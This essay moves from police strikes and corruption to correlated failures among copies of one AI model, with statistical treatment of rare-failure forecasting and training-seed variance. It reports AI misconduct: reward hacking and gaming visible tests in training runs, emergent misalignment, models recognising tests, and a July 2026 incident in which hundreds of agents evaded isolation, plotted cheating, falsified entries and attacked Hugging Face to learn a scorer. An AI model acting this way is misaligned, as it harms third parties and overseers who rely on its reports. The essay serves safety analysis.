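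Andenaes, drawing on Jørgen Trolle's 1945 book *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"), reports that Copenhagen had about ten robberies in the whole of 1939, ten a month by 1943, and more than a hundred a month after the arrests. Thefts reported to insurance companies rose at least tenfold. The courts imposed much harsher penalties on the few criminals who came before them, but this did not make up for the small chance of getting caught.

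Embezzlement and fraud hardly seem to have increased. Andenaes points out that once someone discovers such a crime, it is usually obvious who did it. An embezzling bank clerk had to expect his employer to find out, with or without police.

The removal of the police cannot explain the whole rise. Robbery had already increased twelvefold between 1939 and 1943, goods were scarce, and guns became easier to get towards the end of the war. But wartime conditions do not easily explain why robbery jumped so abruptly after September 1944, or why it rose more than fraud.

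Only some police strikes have led to disorder. When nearly half of Liverpool's policemen stopped work in 1919, looters emptied about 400 shops over several days and the authorities called in the army. London had no outbreak of disorder during a one-day police strike the year before. Even *Deterrence*, a chapter sceptical of punishment, accepts that crime would rise if nobody acted against lawbreakers. Durlauf and Nagin report that studies consistently link a greater police presence to less crime, while very long sentences are hard to justify as a deterrent. These findings agree with the Danish experience.

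Andenaes could not tell from the reports whether existing criminals in Copenhagen and Liverpool had committed more crimes or people who had been honest had begun to steal. He cites the Swedish psychiatrist Olof Kinberg, who studied the French Revolution and other upheavals and concluded that existing criminals were mainly responsible, though people who had until then been only potential criminals also contributed.

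A small increase in the share of people who break a rule can be disastrous. Andenaes imagines a city whose million men commit a hundred rapes a year in total. If the law against rape disappeared and the number rose to a thousand, there would be ten times as many rapes even though at least 999,000 men still committed none.

### What containment depends on

These cases suggest six conditions for keeping a rule-breaking minority under control.

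Enforcement can contain rule-breakers only while they are few, because its capacity is limited. Suppose a country's inspectors can catch 100 corrupt officials a year. An official can make €1,000 a year from bribes but loses €10,000 if caught, so bribery pays only if the risk is below 10%. If 200 officials take bribes, each runs a 50% risk, and anyone who thinks only about money stays honest. If 1,200 take them, the risk is about 8%. Bribery then pays, so officials who were held back only by fear join in, and the risk falls further. The country could therefore have a mostly honest civil service or a mostly corrupt one with the same inspectors and penalties.

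Once corruption is normal, ordinary social pressures help sustain it. An official who refuses bribes makes his colleagues look bad and might report them, so they have reasons to punish him, much as some players punished generous ones. A conditional cooperator sees no point in being the only one who pays taxes. Removing the worst offenders does little good, because most of their replacements will behave the same way.

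Rule-breakers are also easier to contain when they act separately. Five thieves in a village of a hundred each face 99 people who would like to stop them. If the five form a gang, a villager who reports one of them has to worry about the other four. Gang members also come to depend on one another's approval. As Andenaes notes, the group's norms can then cancel out the law's moral influence, and fear of the group can outweigh fear of the courts. Smugglers, price-fixing companies and policemen who cover for each other can survive in a society where most people disapprove of them.

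To contain rule-breakers, other people have to be able to identify them. The Danish robbers were harder to identify than embezzlers, whose names were in the accounts, because they could disappear into a dark street. Andenaes gives another example from Sweden, which banned most private driving at weekends in 1956 to save petrol. Stolen cars were easy to notice on the empty roads, and weekend car thefts reportedly fell considerably. Identification fails most easily with someone charming and patient, who may do nothing wrong for years, or who moves to another town whenever people learn of his reputation.

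Containment also depends on rule-breakers being no stronger than everyone else. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining forces with others. The *kunlangeta* might have been the best fighter in the village, but others could still attack him when his back was turned. This rough equality disappears when one side has far better weapons, more money or legal protection. The unarmed Danish watch corps could do little about armed robbers, and the diplomats in New York were immune by treaty. A warlord or a very rich man can have more power than the officials who are supposed to restrain him.

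Most containment comes after the fact, so it works only if someone can stop the rule-breaker before he has done intolerable harm. A shop can survive a cashier who steals thirty euros a week until the owner notices. In the Swedish records, 40% of violent convictions were people's first, and even a perfect response to every conviction would have come too late to prevent those. A society can absorb many first offences, though some are terrible for the victims. It can't rely on punishment when a single act would kill hundreds of people, as when a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner. It then has to use checks beforehand, such as licences, medical examinations and rules requiring two people to be present. These checks give less protection than they seem to if the people who check each other share the same excuse, as Elena and her colleague did.

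Finally, rule-breakers must not run the institutions that are meant to contain them. Every country forbids its police and civil servants to take bribes, but Andenaes thought that few kinds of crime vary as much between countries as corruption among these officials, and that it weakens the effect of every other law. A burglar who can pay the police to ignore him faces only the restraints that people faced in Copenhagen in 1944, however many officers are on patrol.

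Callous people are particularly dangerous in high office, and some may reach it more easily than other people do. Boldness helps in interviews and election campaigns, and a lack of scruples makes it easier to remove rivals. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, 2019) combined earlier studies and found that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders, and slightly less effective once they had. These weak relationships do not support the popular idea that psychopaths run most companies and governments.

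But even a weak relationship between psychopathy and success in gaining power would make some difference among the most powerful people. Suppose both follow bell curves and correlate at only 0.1. If 1.2% of the whole population counted as psychopathic, about 2.3% of the most powerful 1% would. Psychopaths would still be a small minority of leaders, but they would be almost twice as common as among the public, and each could do far more harm than a dishonest person in an ordinary job.

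High office can remove several of the other conditions. A callous president has allies, bodyguards and control over secret files, and he may be able to start a war before anyone can stop him. He doesn't need many callous followers, because people with ordinary consciences will carry out much of what he wants if he takes responsibility for it, as Milgram's experimenter did. Fixed terms, independent courts and a free press are meant to restrain a president as Boehm's foragers restrained a bully, but they work only as long as the judges and editors do not owe him their jobs.

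## What does a small failure rate mean when one AI runs as many copies?

Societies can usually contain rule-breakers who are few and act separately. Failures among copies of one AI model may be neither few nor separate, because a fault that training leaves in the model is present in every copy. A 1% failure rate can therefore have very different effects among copies than among people, even when the average number of failures is the same.

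### A hundred failures, or none, or ten thousand

A bank needs 10,000 clerks to approve invoices. It wants them to have a constraint against approving an invoice they know to be false, even when approving it would help them meet a target. If the bank hires people, and each has an independent 1% chance of lacking the constraint, we expect 100 clerks to lack it. The standard deviation is about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), so the actual number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130.

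Now suppose the bank instead runs 10,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model lacks the constraint. The bank has a 99% chance of having no bad clerks and a 1% chance of having 10,000. The expected number is still 100, but the standard deviation is 995.

The 1% is a share of people in the human case and a share of training runs in the model's case. If a company repeated the whole training a hundred times with small random differences, about one of the resulting models would lack the constraint. Companies do not normally train a large model that many times, so the figure would usually be someone's judgement rather than a count.

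One advantage of a shared fault is that it is easier to find. The bank would have to test all 10,000 human clerks to find the bad ones, but testing one copy of a model tests every copy. If a model without the constraint approved half of all false invoices, it would have about a one in a million chance of rejecting all twenty in a test. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances would be harder to find this way.

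### Partly shared failures

Most real groups fall between these extremes. People are not fully independent, as Elena and her colleague showed when they both signed false safety records in the same busy quarter. Copies do not always behave identically, because they work in different contexts. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if all copies fail together or not at all. For *N* copies that each have a chance *p* of failing, and the same correlation between any two,

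variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The first factor, *Np*(1 − *p*), is the variance for independent failures, which here is 99. The second factor accounts for each copy's correlation with the 9,999 others, so even a weak correlation has a large effect. If ρ is 0.01, the second factor is about 101, the variance is about 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100, ten times what it would be for independent failures.

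With a correlation of 0.01 between copies, when one copy fails, the chance that another fails rises from 1% to about 2%. An observer who compared two copies would hardly notice this correlation.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that a second copy fails if the first does | Standard deviation among 10,000 copies | Chance that both of two copies fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 100 | 0.02% |
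| 0.1 | 11% | 315 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 100% | 995 | 1% |

The last column matters if the bank requires two approvals for every large payment. As with the lift records, a second approval helps only when the two clerks fail at different times. Both fail 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent, but 1% of the time if they share every failure, in which case adding a third or a tenth copy would not help either. Even at a correlation of 0.1, both fail eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

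We still can't work out from the correlation how likely it is that every copy will fail. Suppose training runs produce models with failure rates mostly between 0% and 3%, and the copies of each model fail independently at that model's rate. Or suppose one training run in about 10,000 produces a model whose copies all fail, while in every other run the copies fail independently just under 1% of the time. Both cases can have an average of 100 failures and a correlation of 0.01. But in the first case, more than half of the copies would practically never fail together, while in the second, all of them would fail together in about one run in 10,000. As with the dishonest cashiers, the average and standard deviation do not determine how likely extreme outcomes are.

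### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers have long hoped to make failures independent by having different people do the same job separately. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

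*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on the same million inputs.

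The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight of them failed together. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). One program from Irvine failed on just 97 inputs, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same ones. Independence predicts less than one overlap for that pair. (It is one of the most extreme pairs in the experiment.)

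The students tended to go wrong in the same places without copying from each other, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound mathematics but gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program.

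Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had been fairly cautious. It warned that the result came from one small problem and might not extend to others, and it claimed only that several versions may be less reliable than the usual calculation suggests, not that they are useless.

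*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Agents from several companies wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the entrance test. By Shape of Code's calculation, independent failures would have produced about 6 shared failures in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. These totals are so similar that the same few hundred difficult inputs may have caused failures in all three languages, though the totals alone can't prove it.

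So failures can be strongly correlated even among programs with different authors. Copies of one model have far more in common than these programs did, and we should expect them to fail together more often on the same input.

### Failures that depend on the context

Copies usually get different inputs, however. The bank's model may have the constraint but still fail in certain contexts. For example, it may reject false invoices except when the covering letter claims that a court has ordered payment. Every copy has this weakness, but if a random 1% of invoices come with such a letter, about 100 copies will fail on their next invoice. The bank's records will look just like those of 10,000 people who fail independently.

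That changes when somebody sends the same letter to all 10,000 copies and they all fail. The model hasn't changed, but the contexts are now alike, so the correlation between the copies' failures has risen from about 0 to about 1. The bank can therefore learn little from a correlation measured during ordinary use about what would happen if one document, instruction or software update reached every copy.

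Even when contexts vary independently, a very small failure rate makes at least one failure likely over enough tasks. If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of a failure, the chance of completing a million tasks without one is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If the copies do a million tasks a day, that chance rises to about 95% by the end of the third day.

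*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people send language models (AI models that produce text) billions of queries a day. At that scale, a failure that occurs once in a million queries would happen about a thousand times in every billion.

The 63% chance applies if the tasks are unrelated. If they came in batches of 1,000 identical tasks, and every copy responded to the same task in the same way, the chance of any failure in a million tasks would be only about 0.1%, but a failure would happen 1,000 times at once. The average is one failure per million tasks in both cases.

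### What a clean record shows

The bank might test the model on 10,000 invoices before using it and find no failures. Surgeons are in the same position when an operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three, a simple formula from the statistician Hanley. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, and *n* is more than about 30, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most 3/*n*.

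The rule follows from the calculation above. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. When that rate is small, it is very close to 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, so the bank could still face 3,000 failures if the copies then process ten million invoices.

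The figure of 3,000 false approvals is an upper limit, not a forecast, and a bank that planned for that many might spend far too much on preventing them. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such limits out of caution can make mistakes when they base later decisions on them, and recommends using whatever else is known about the risk.

By the same rule, the bank needs three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that failures occur less than once in a million tasks, and three billion for less than once in a billion. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that software needs when lives depend on it. They add that experiments also can't justify assuming that different versions of the software fail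 independently at such low rates, so using several versions doesn't solve the problem.

The tests also have to differ from one another. If the bank tests 10,000 copies on one invoice, it learns a lot about how the AI handles that invoice but very little about how it handles others.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A record with no failures contains more information than the count of zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use that extra information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that would appear only over many more queries.

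Their method starts from the randomness in how a language model picks its words. If somebody sends the same query a thousand times, the model may refuse 999 times and give dangerous help once. A query's elicitation probability for a behaviour is the share of its answers that show that behaviour. This probability distinguishes a query that works one time in fifty from one that works one time in a billion, which a single refusal cannot do.

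Angell and colleagues found that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave 313 harmful requests to several fairly small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose each word at random in proportion to its likelihood, as models normally do, and the researchers tried each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

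Most of the danger often comes from a few queries. Suppose 999 of 1,000 queries have an elicitation probability of one in a million and the other has an elicitation probability of 10%. If each gets one answer, the expected number of failures is about 0.101, and the one bad query contributes 0.1 of that. The risk depends on how bad the worst queries are, so examining a typical query reveals almost nothing about it. A larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village.

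Jones and colleagues therefore look only at the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and compare the scores with how rare such queries are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect the scores to rise in a straight line as the queries become rarer on a logarithmic scale. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it to queries too rare to appear in the test.

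A simplified example with two points shows what this line means:

- One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, or 10 to the power −6.
- One query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of at least one in ten thousand, or 10 to the power −4.
- So when queries become ten times as rare, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4.
- If this continues, the exponent for one query in 10,000 will be about 2.7, which is a probability of about one in 460.
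- For one query in 100,000 it will be about 1.8, or one in 60.

A developer who tested 1,000 such queries might well see no failures. The forecast would still be that the worst of 100,000 queries will probably produce a failure about one time in 60.

The researchers can use the same line to estimate how many queries have an elicitation probability above some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if every query is answered once. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure, because many small probabilities add up.

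### How good are the forecasts?

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological subjects. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For the worst query, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

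But the average error was a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the ones that missed must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so tiny that the absolute errors were below 0.02. Errors of that size are tolerable for a developer who expects a few thousand queries, but not for one who expects billions, because a tiny probability multiplied by billions may be a large number of failures.

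The researchers also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under various standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant. They predicted the highest probability of a bad answer with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it has a real task.

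The forecasts have other weaknesses. The line is fitted to only ten points, so luck in the choice of test queries can tilt it. The largest sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while real use may be a million times larger. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many other words.

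Angell and colleagues criticise this reliance on hand-made substitutes and offer a way to estimate how often a model actually gives harmful answers. They alter the model so that it gives such answers much more often, then correct for how much less likely the original model was to give each one. An answer that the altered model gives a thousand times as often as the original counts for a thousandth as much. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. Their estimates could make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues more accurate, but the forecasts would still rest on the same assumption.

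### Do the tests resemble real use?

The method and the rule of three both assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. A bank that tests its model on last year's invoices learns how the model handles similar invoices, but a fraudster will send a different kind. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change, and they note that people who want to misuse a model will adapt to it.

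Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) likewise found that their estimates varied greatly with how they generated the prompts. They describe their probabilities as standardised comparisons between models, not as estimates of what would happen in use.

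The obvious answer is to test on real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last answer from conversations between users and OpenAI's existing models and had a new model write its own. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after the new models' release.

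The worst prediction for one model was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers expected a form of cheating called "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and it occurred in 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real working environments, such as the tools the model could use, rather than from changes in what people asked. If the simulation had matched the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

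Even a sample this large has a limit. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. Something just below that threshold could still happen nearly 300 times in ten million conversations. They also warn that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, in which case the failures that matter most could be missing from the test altogether. (Jonas, the clerk who stays honest because of the auditors, might do the same.)

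### How many failures does it take to do harm?

Whether shared failures are worse than independent ones depends on the harm. In the bank example, we assume that every clerk without the constraint will eventually do what it would have prevented.

| | 10,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of lacking the constraint | 10,000 copies of a model with a 1% chance of lacking it |
|---|---|---|
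| Expected number of failures | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one failure | practically 100% | 1% |
| Chance of at least 1,000 failures | practically 0% | 1% |

When harms add up, as when each bad clerk costs the bank €1,000, the expected loss is €100,000 whether the bank employs people or copies of one AI. The bank may still prefer people, because their losses will be close to €100,000 every time and it can budget for that. With the copies, it has a 1% chance of losing €10 million, which could ruin it.

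Other harms need only one employee to fail. If any single clerk can sell the password to every customer's account, the bank with 10,000 people almost certainly employs someone who would do it, while the bank with 10,000 copies has a 99% chance of employing nobody who would. Sharing the fault makes the bank safer from this kind of harm. Large organisations of people survive partly because they rarely give every employee the power to destroy them.

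Some harms happen only when many clerks fail at once. The bank might survive 900 false approvals in a day but run out of cash after 1,000. Independent people will practically never make 1,000, which is about 90 standard deviations above the average, but copies have a 1% chance of doing so. The same goes for any safeguard that relies on most clerks being honest, such as a vote among them or a colleague who reports what she sees.

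If the failures depend on context, the bank needs to know how often the dangerous context turns up to judge the risk of a stolen password. One failure in a million tasks is too many when the copies do a million tasks a day. To judge the risk of a run on its cash, the bank also needs to know whether the same context can reach a thousand copies before anyone notices.

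## How much do trained models, and copies of one model, vary in conduct?

The bank in the last section needed to know how much one training run differs from another, and how often copies of one model fail together. Researchers have begun to measure both. Models from different companies differ widely in conduct, and the same training can produce an honest model or a cheating one by chance. Copies of one model can behave well in most situations but almost all misbehave in a particular one, as hundreds did in July 2026.

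### Differences between models

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios, most of which made good conduct awkward or difficult. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a start-up accelerator, and the model has to stick to its criticism. Another AI, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the replies from 1 to 5, with 4 or higher counting as a pass.

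Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the most scenarios (90.0%) and Mistral Large 3 the fewest (42.8%). The average was 64%, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The low-scoring models did not form a separate group, much as psychopaths do not seem to be a separate group of people.

A Claude model did the grading and Claude models took the first two places, but Petrova and Burden report almost no sign of favouritism. In 50 conversations that people also graded, the human and AI grades correlated at 0.84. But the human and AI graders agreed on whether a reply was a pass, a borderline case or a failure only 70% of the time (30 of the 50 were deliberately hard to judge), and they often gave different reasons.

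The scenarios covered 37 kinds of behaviour, such as flattering users, protecting privacy and accepting correction. Models that did well on one usually did well on the others. A single general factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next factor for only 7.8%. This general factor resembles the dark factor in human personality, and here too the overlap may have many separate causes. A company that trains its model carefully to be honest probably also trains it carefully to protect privacy. More capable models also tended to behave better. Among the 19 models with a score on an index of general capability, that score correlated with the general factor at 0.72.

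The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, far above the 0.2 that Hartshorne and May found between tests of children's honesty. However, each behaviour's grade averages about 24 scenarios, and averaging raises correlations. By the formula for combining tests, correlations of only about 0.05 between single scenarios would be enough to produce 0.54. A model's overall grade may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do in any one situation, as a child's general honesty was to how the child would behave on any one test.

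Self-preservation was the exception. Its correlation with the general factor was −0.11, which is too close to zero to interpret with 24 models. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that well-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves, but a high grade on their scale means good conduct, so a negative correlation would seem to mean the opposite.

Models with similar overall rates of misconduct can misbehave in very different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples) makes a model misbehave in matters that the examples did not cover. They tracked eight kinds of misconduct across eight models and 13 sets of examples. A bank choosing a model to approve invoices would want to know its record on fraud, because a low overall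 rate of misconduct does not guarantee a low rate of fraud.

### The same training, repeated

Researchers can repeat an AI model's training with the same data and settings but a different random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. This is close to raising the same child many times, which nobody can do. Large models are too expensive to train many times from the beginning, so researchers usually use small models or repeat only the last stage of training.

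*hacktrace* (2026) reports ten repetitions of a training run in which a model learned to write programs. The model's programs had to pass some visible tests, and the researchers also ran tests that it could not see. The runs ended in three different ways:

- In seven, the model gamed the visible tests. It passed them on at least 90% of the problems, but passed the full set on fewer than 2%.
- In two, it collapsed and could no longer solve anything.
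- In one, the researchers classed it as honest, though it passed the visible tests on only 8% of the problems and the full set on none.

So the only honest model was also nearly useless. Another ten runs, with one training setting changed, produced seven honest models, two that gamed the tests and one that collapsed. The seven honest models passed the full set of tests on 23% to 45% of the problems. The change apparently helped, but a company that trained once would still not know which kind of model to expect. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the odds precisely, since seven out of ten is compatible with a true share of about 35% to 93%.

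Whether a remedy works can also depend on chance. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several ways of training models to give consistent answers. One of them reduced cheating by 27.7 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 28.6 points, and cheating became more common in about a fifth of runs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried to produce emergent misalignment in 12 open models with several seeds each, and only two showed it consistently across seeds.

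In other experiments the seed matters less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on five versions of each model, trained on the same examples with different seeds. The largest difference was in a small Llama model, which had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Both versions were far worse than the model before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to get a better result from one fine-tuning by varying how quickly the model learned. Among runs that learned the task equally well, the researchers found none that was clearly better behaved.

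These results may differ because of how the models learn. In ordinary fine-tuning, every run copies the same examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives rewards for some of them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that runs with different seeds can then produce different answers and so earn different rewards. A model that happens to find a way to game the tests is rewarded for it, so it does it more often and is rewarded again. One that finds an honest solution first may learn to solve tasks honestly instead. If that is right, chance should matter most in reinforcement learning, which is used to teach models to carry out long tasks, though few of these studies compare it directly with fine-tuning.

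Models from two training runs with similar averages may also fail on different requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports this for prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. A bank that used models from several training runs might therefore make its clerks' failures more independent, even if the average number of failures did not fall.

### A little more training

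A short further round of training can change a model's conduct more than the seed does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. Average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained the same models on the right answers, and the average fell to 0.43. The largest model recovered best, with its harmfulness falling to 0.18.

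These scores overstate how harmful the models usually were, because the researchers generated ten answers to each prompt and counted only the most harmful. That is reasonable if one bad answer is enough to do damage. The fine-tuned models also rated themselves as more harmful, so questioning a model may sometimes reveal that its conduct has changed, unless it has also learned to lie about it.

Extra training can change a model's conduct even when it has nothing to do with morality. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model on 519 examples of shorter, plainer answers. Its answers to questions about investments then included warnings, such as that customers could lose their money, about 22 percentage points less often. Most of the drop came from the answers being shorter. Han also tried a variant meant to keep the answers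 short but cautious, and its results differed greatly across three seeds. If a human adviser had left out such warnings, we might have blamed a weaker conscience.

Whatever the cause, these changes affect every copy of the retrained model.

### One model, asked the same thing many times

The randomness in how a model picks words can change its decision even when the request stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the share of harmful requests that a model refused on some attempts and complied with on others. The average was 19.4% at a commonly used level of randomness and 7.8% at the lowest.

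Even a model that researchers have deliberately made worse behaves acceptably most of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three such models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. Each answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times. Between 26.8% and 34.5% of the answers were misaligned. Rates like these could arise because a model always gives misaligned answers to about a third of the prompts, or because it gives them to every prompt about a third of the time.

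Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to tell these cases apart. They ask one fixed model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Copies of the model share its bias but give different answers because of the variance.

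Suppose a bank shows every copy of a model 100 false invoices. Model A always approves one particular invoice and rejects the other 99. Every copy makes the same mistake, so all of its error is bias. Model B approves each invoice 1% of the time. It makes just as many mistakes on average, but 99% of its error is variance. (If we count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, its average answer to each invoice is 0.01. The squared bias is 0.0001 and the total error is 0.01.)

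Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their mistakes were less consistent. On easy questions, larger models' mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were no more consistent, and perhaps less so, though that trend was noisy.

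If this holds for serious misconduct, it is fairly good news for anyone who runs many copies. The researchers averaged several answers to the same question and found that the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Ten copies of Model B would almost never all approve a false invoice, but ten copies of Model A would. However, averaging doesn't help once a copy has done something irreversible.

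Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure doesn't support a conclusion that strong. In our example, any act that a model commits 1% of the time counts as 99% variance, even if the model pursues the same goal with the same skill each time. A high share of variance shows that we can't predict which copy will fail, but it doesn't show that the failure will be aimless.

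The choice of tasks also limits these findings. Bias and variance are easy to define when a question has a right answer, and most of these questions tested knowledge or skill, not willingness to break a rule. The researchers also believe their tasks did not reward the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. They worry that when training does reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models get more capable.

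### Seven hundred agents and one target

A model's conduct also varies with the situation. In the study of 24 models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.88 out of 5 in scenarios about safety but 4.03 in scenarios where someone tried to get around its rules.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible, because the specified weakness did not let anyone in.

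Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated what happened next. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They mostly discussed how to cheat on the exercises. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked.

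The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which agents we count. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, which gives these figures:

| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All the agents OpenAI launched | at least 20,000 | at most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents active during the attack that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began | 533 | over 90% |

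All three shares are correct, but the last is the most worrying. If each of those 533 agents had independently joined with a probability of 3.5%, we would expect about 19 to join, but more than 480 did. Most of these agents had probably reached the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample. Wijk and colleagues say that some that joined may have taken part only briefly.

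The first row doesn't show that the other agents behaved well. If OpenAI gave out the exercises evenly, at least 6,000 agents had an impossible one, so most of those agents never used the board. Some may have given up honestly, but others may have cheated on their own or run out of time before they found the board.

Someone watching a few agents work on exercises that could be completed might easily have missed all this. The investigators had to rely on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it made mistakes that they took some time to notice. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

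Hundreds of these agents pursued the same aim, which was to get a passing score on exercises that nobody could pass honestly. We might have expected their failures to be less consistent, since they took many actions over several days. They also made plenty of scattered mistakes, such as misunderstanding one another's messages and ruining their own runs. Their shared aim is close to the case of rewarding the wrong thing, which Hägele and colleagues had set aside.

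### Shared weights, shared tasks or persuasion?

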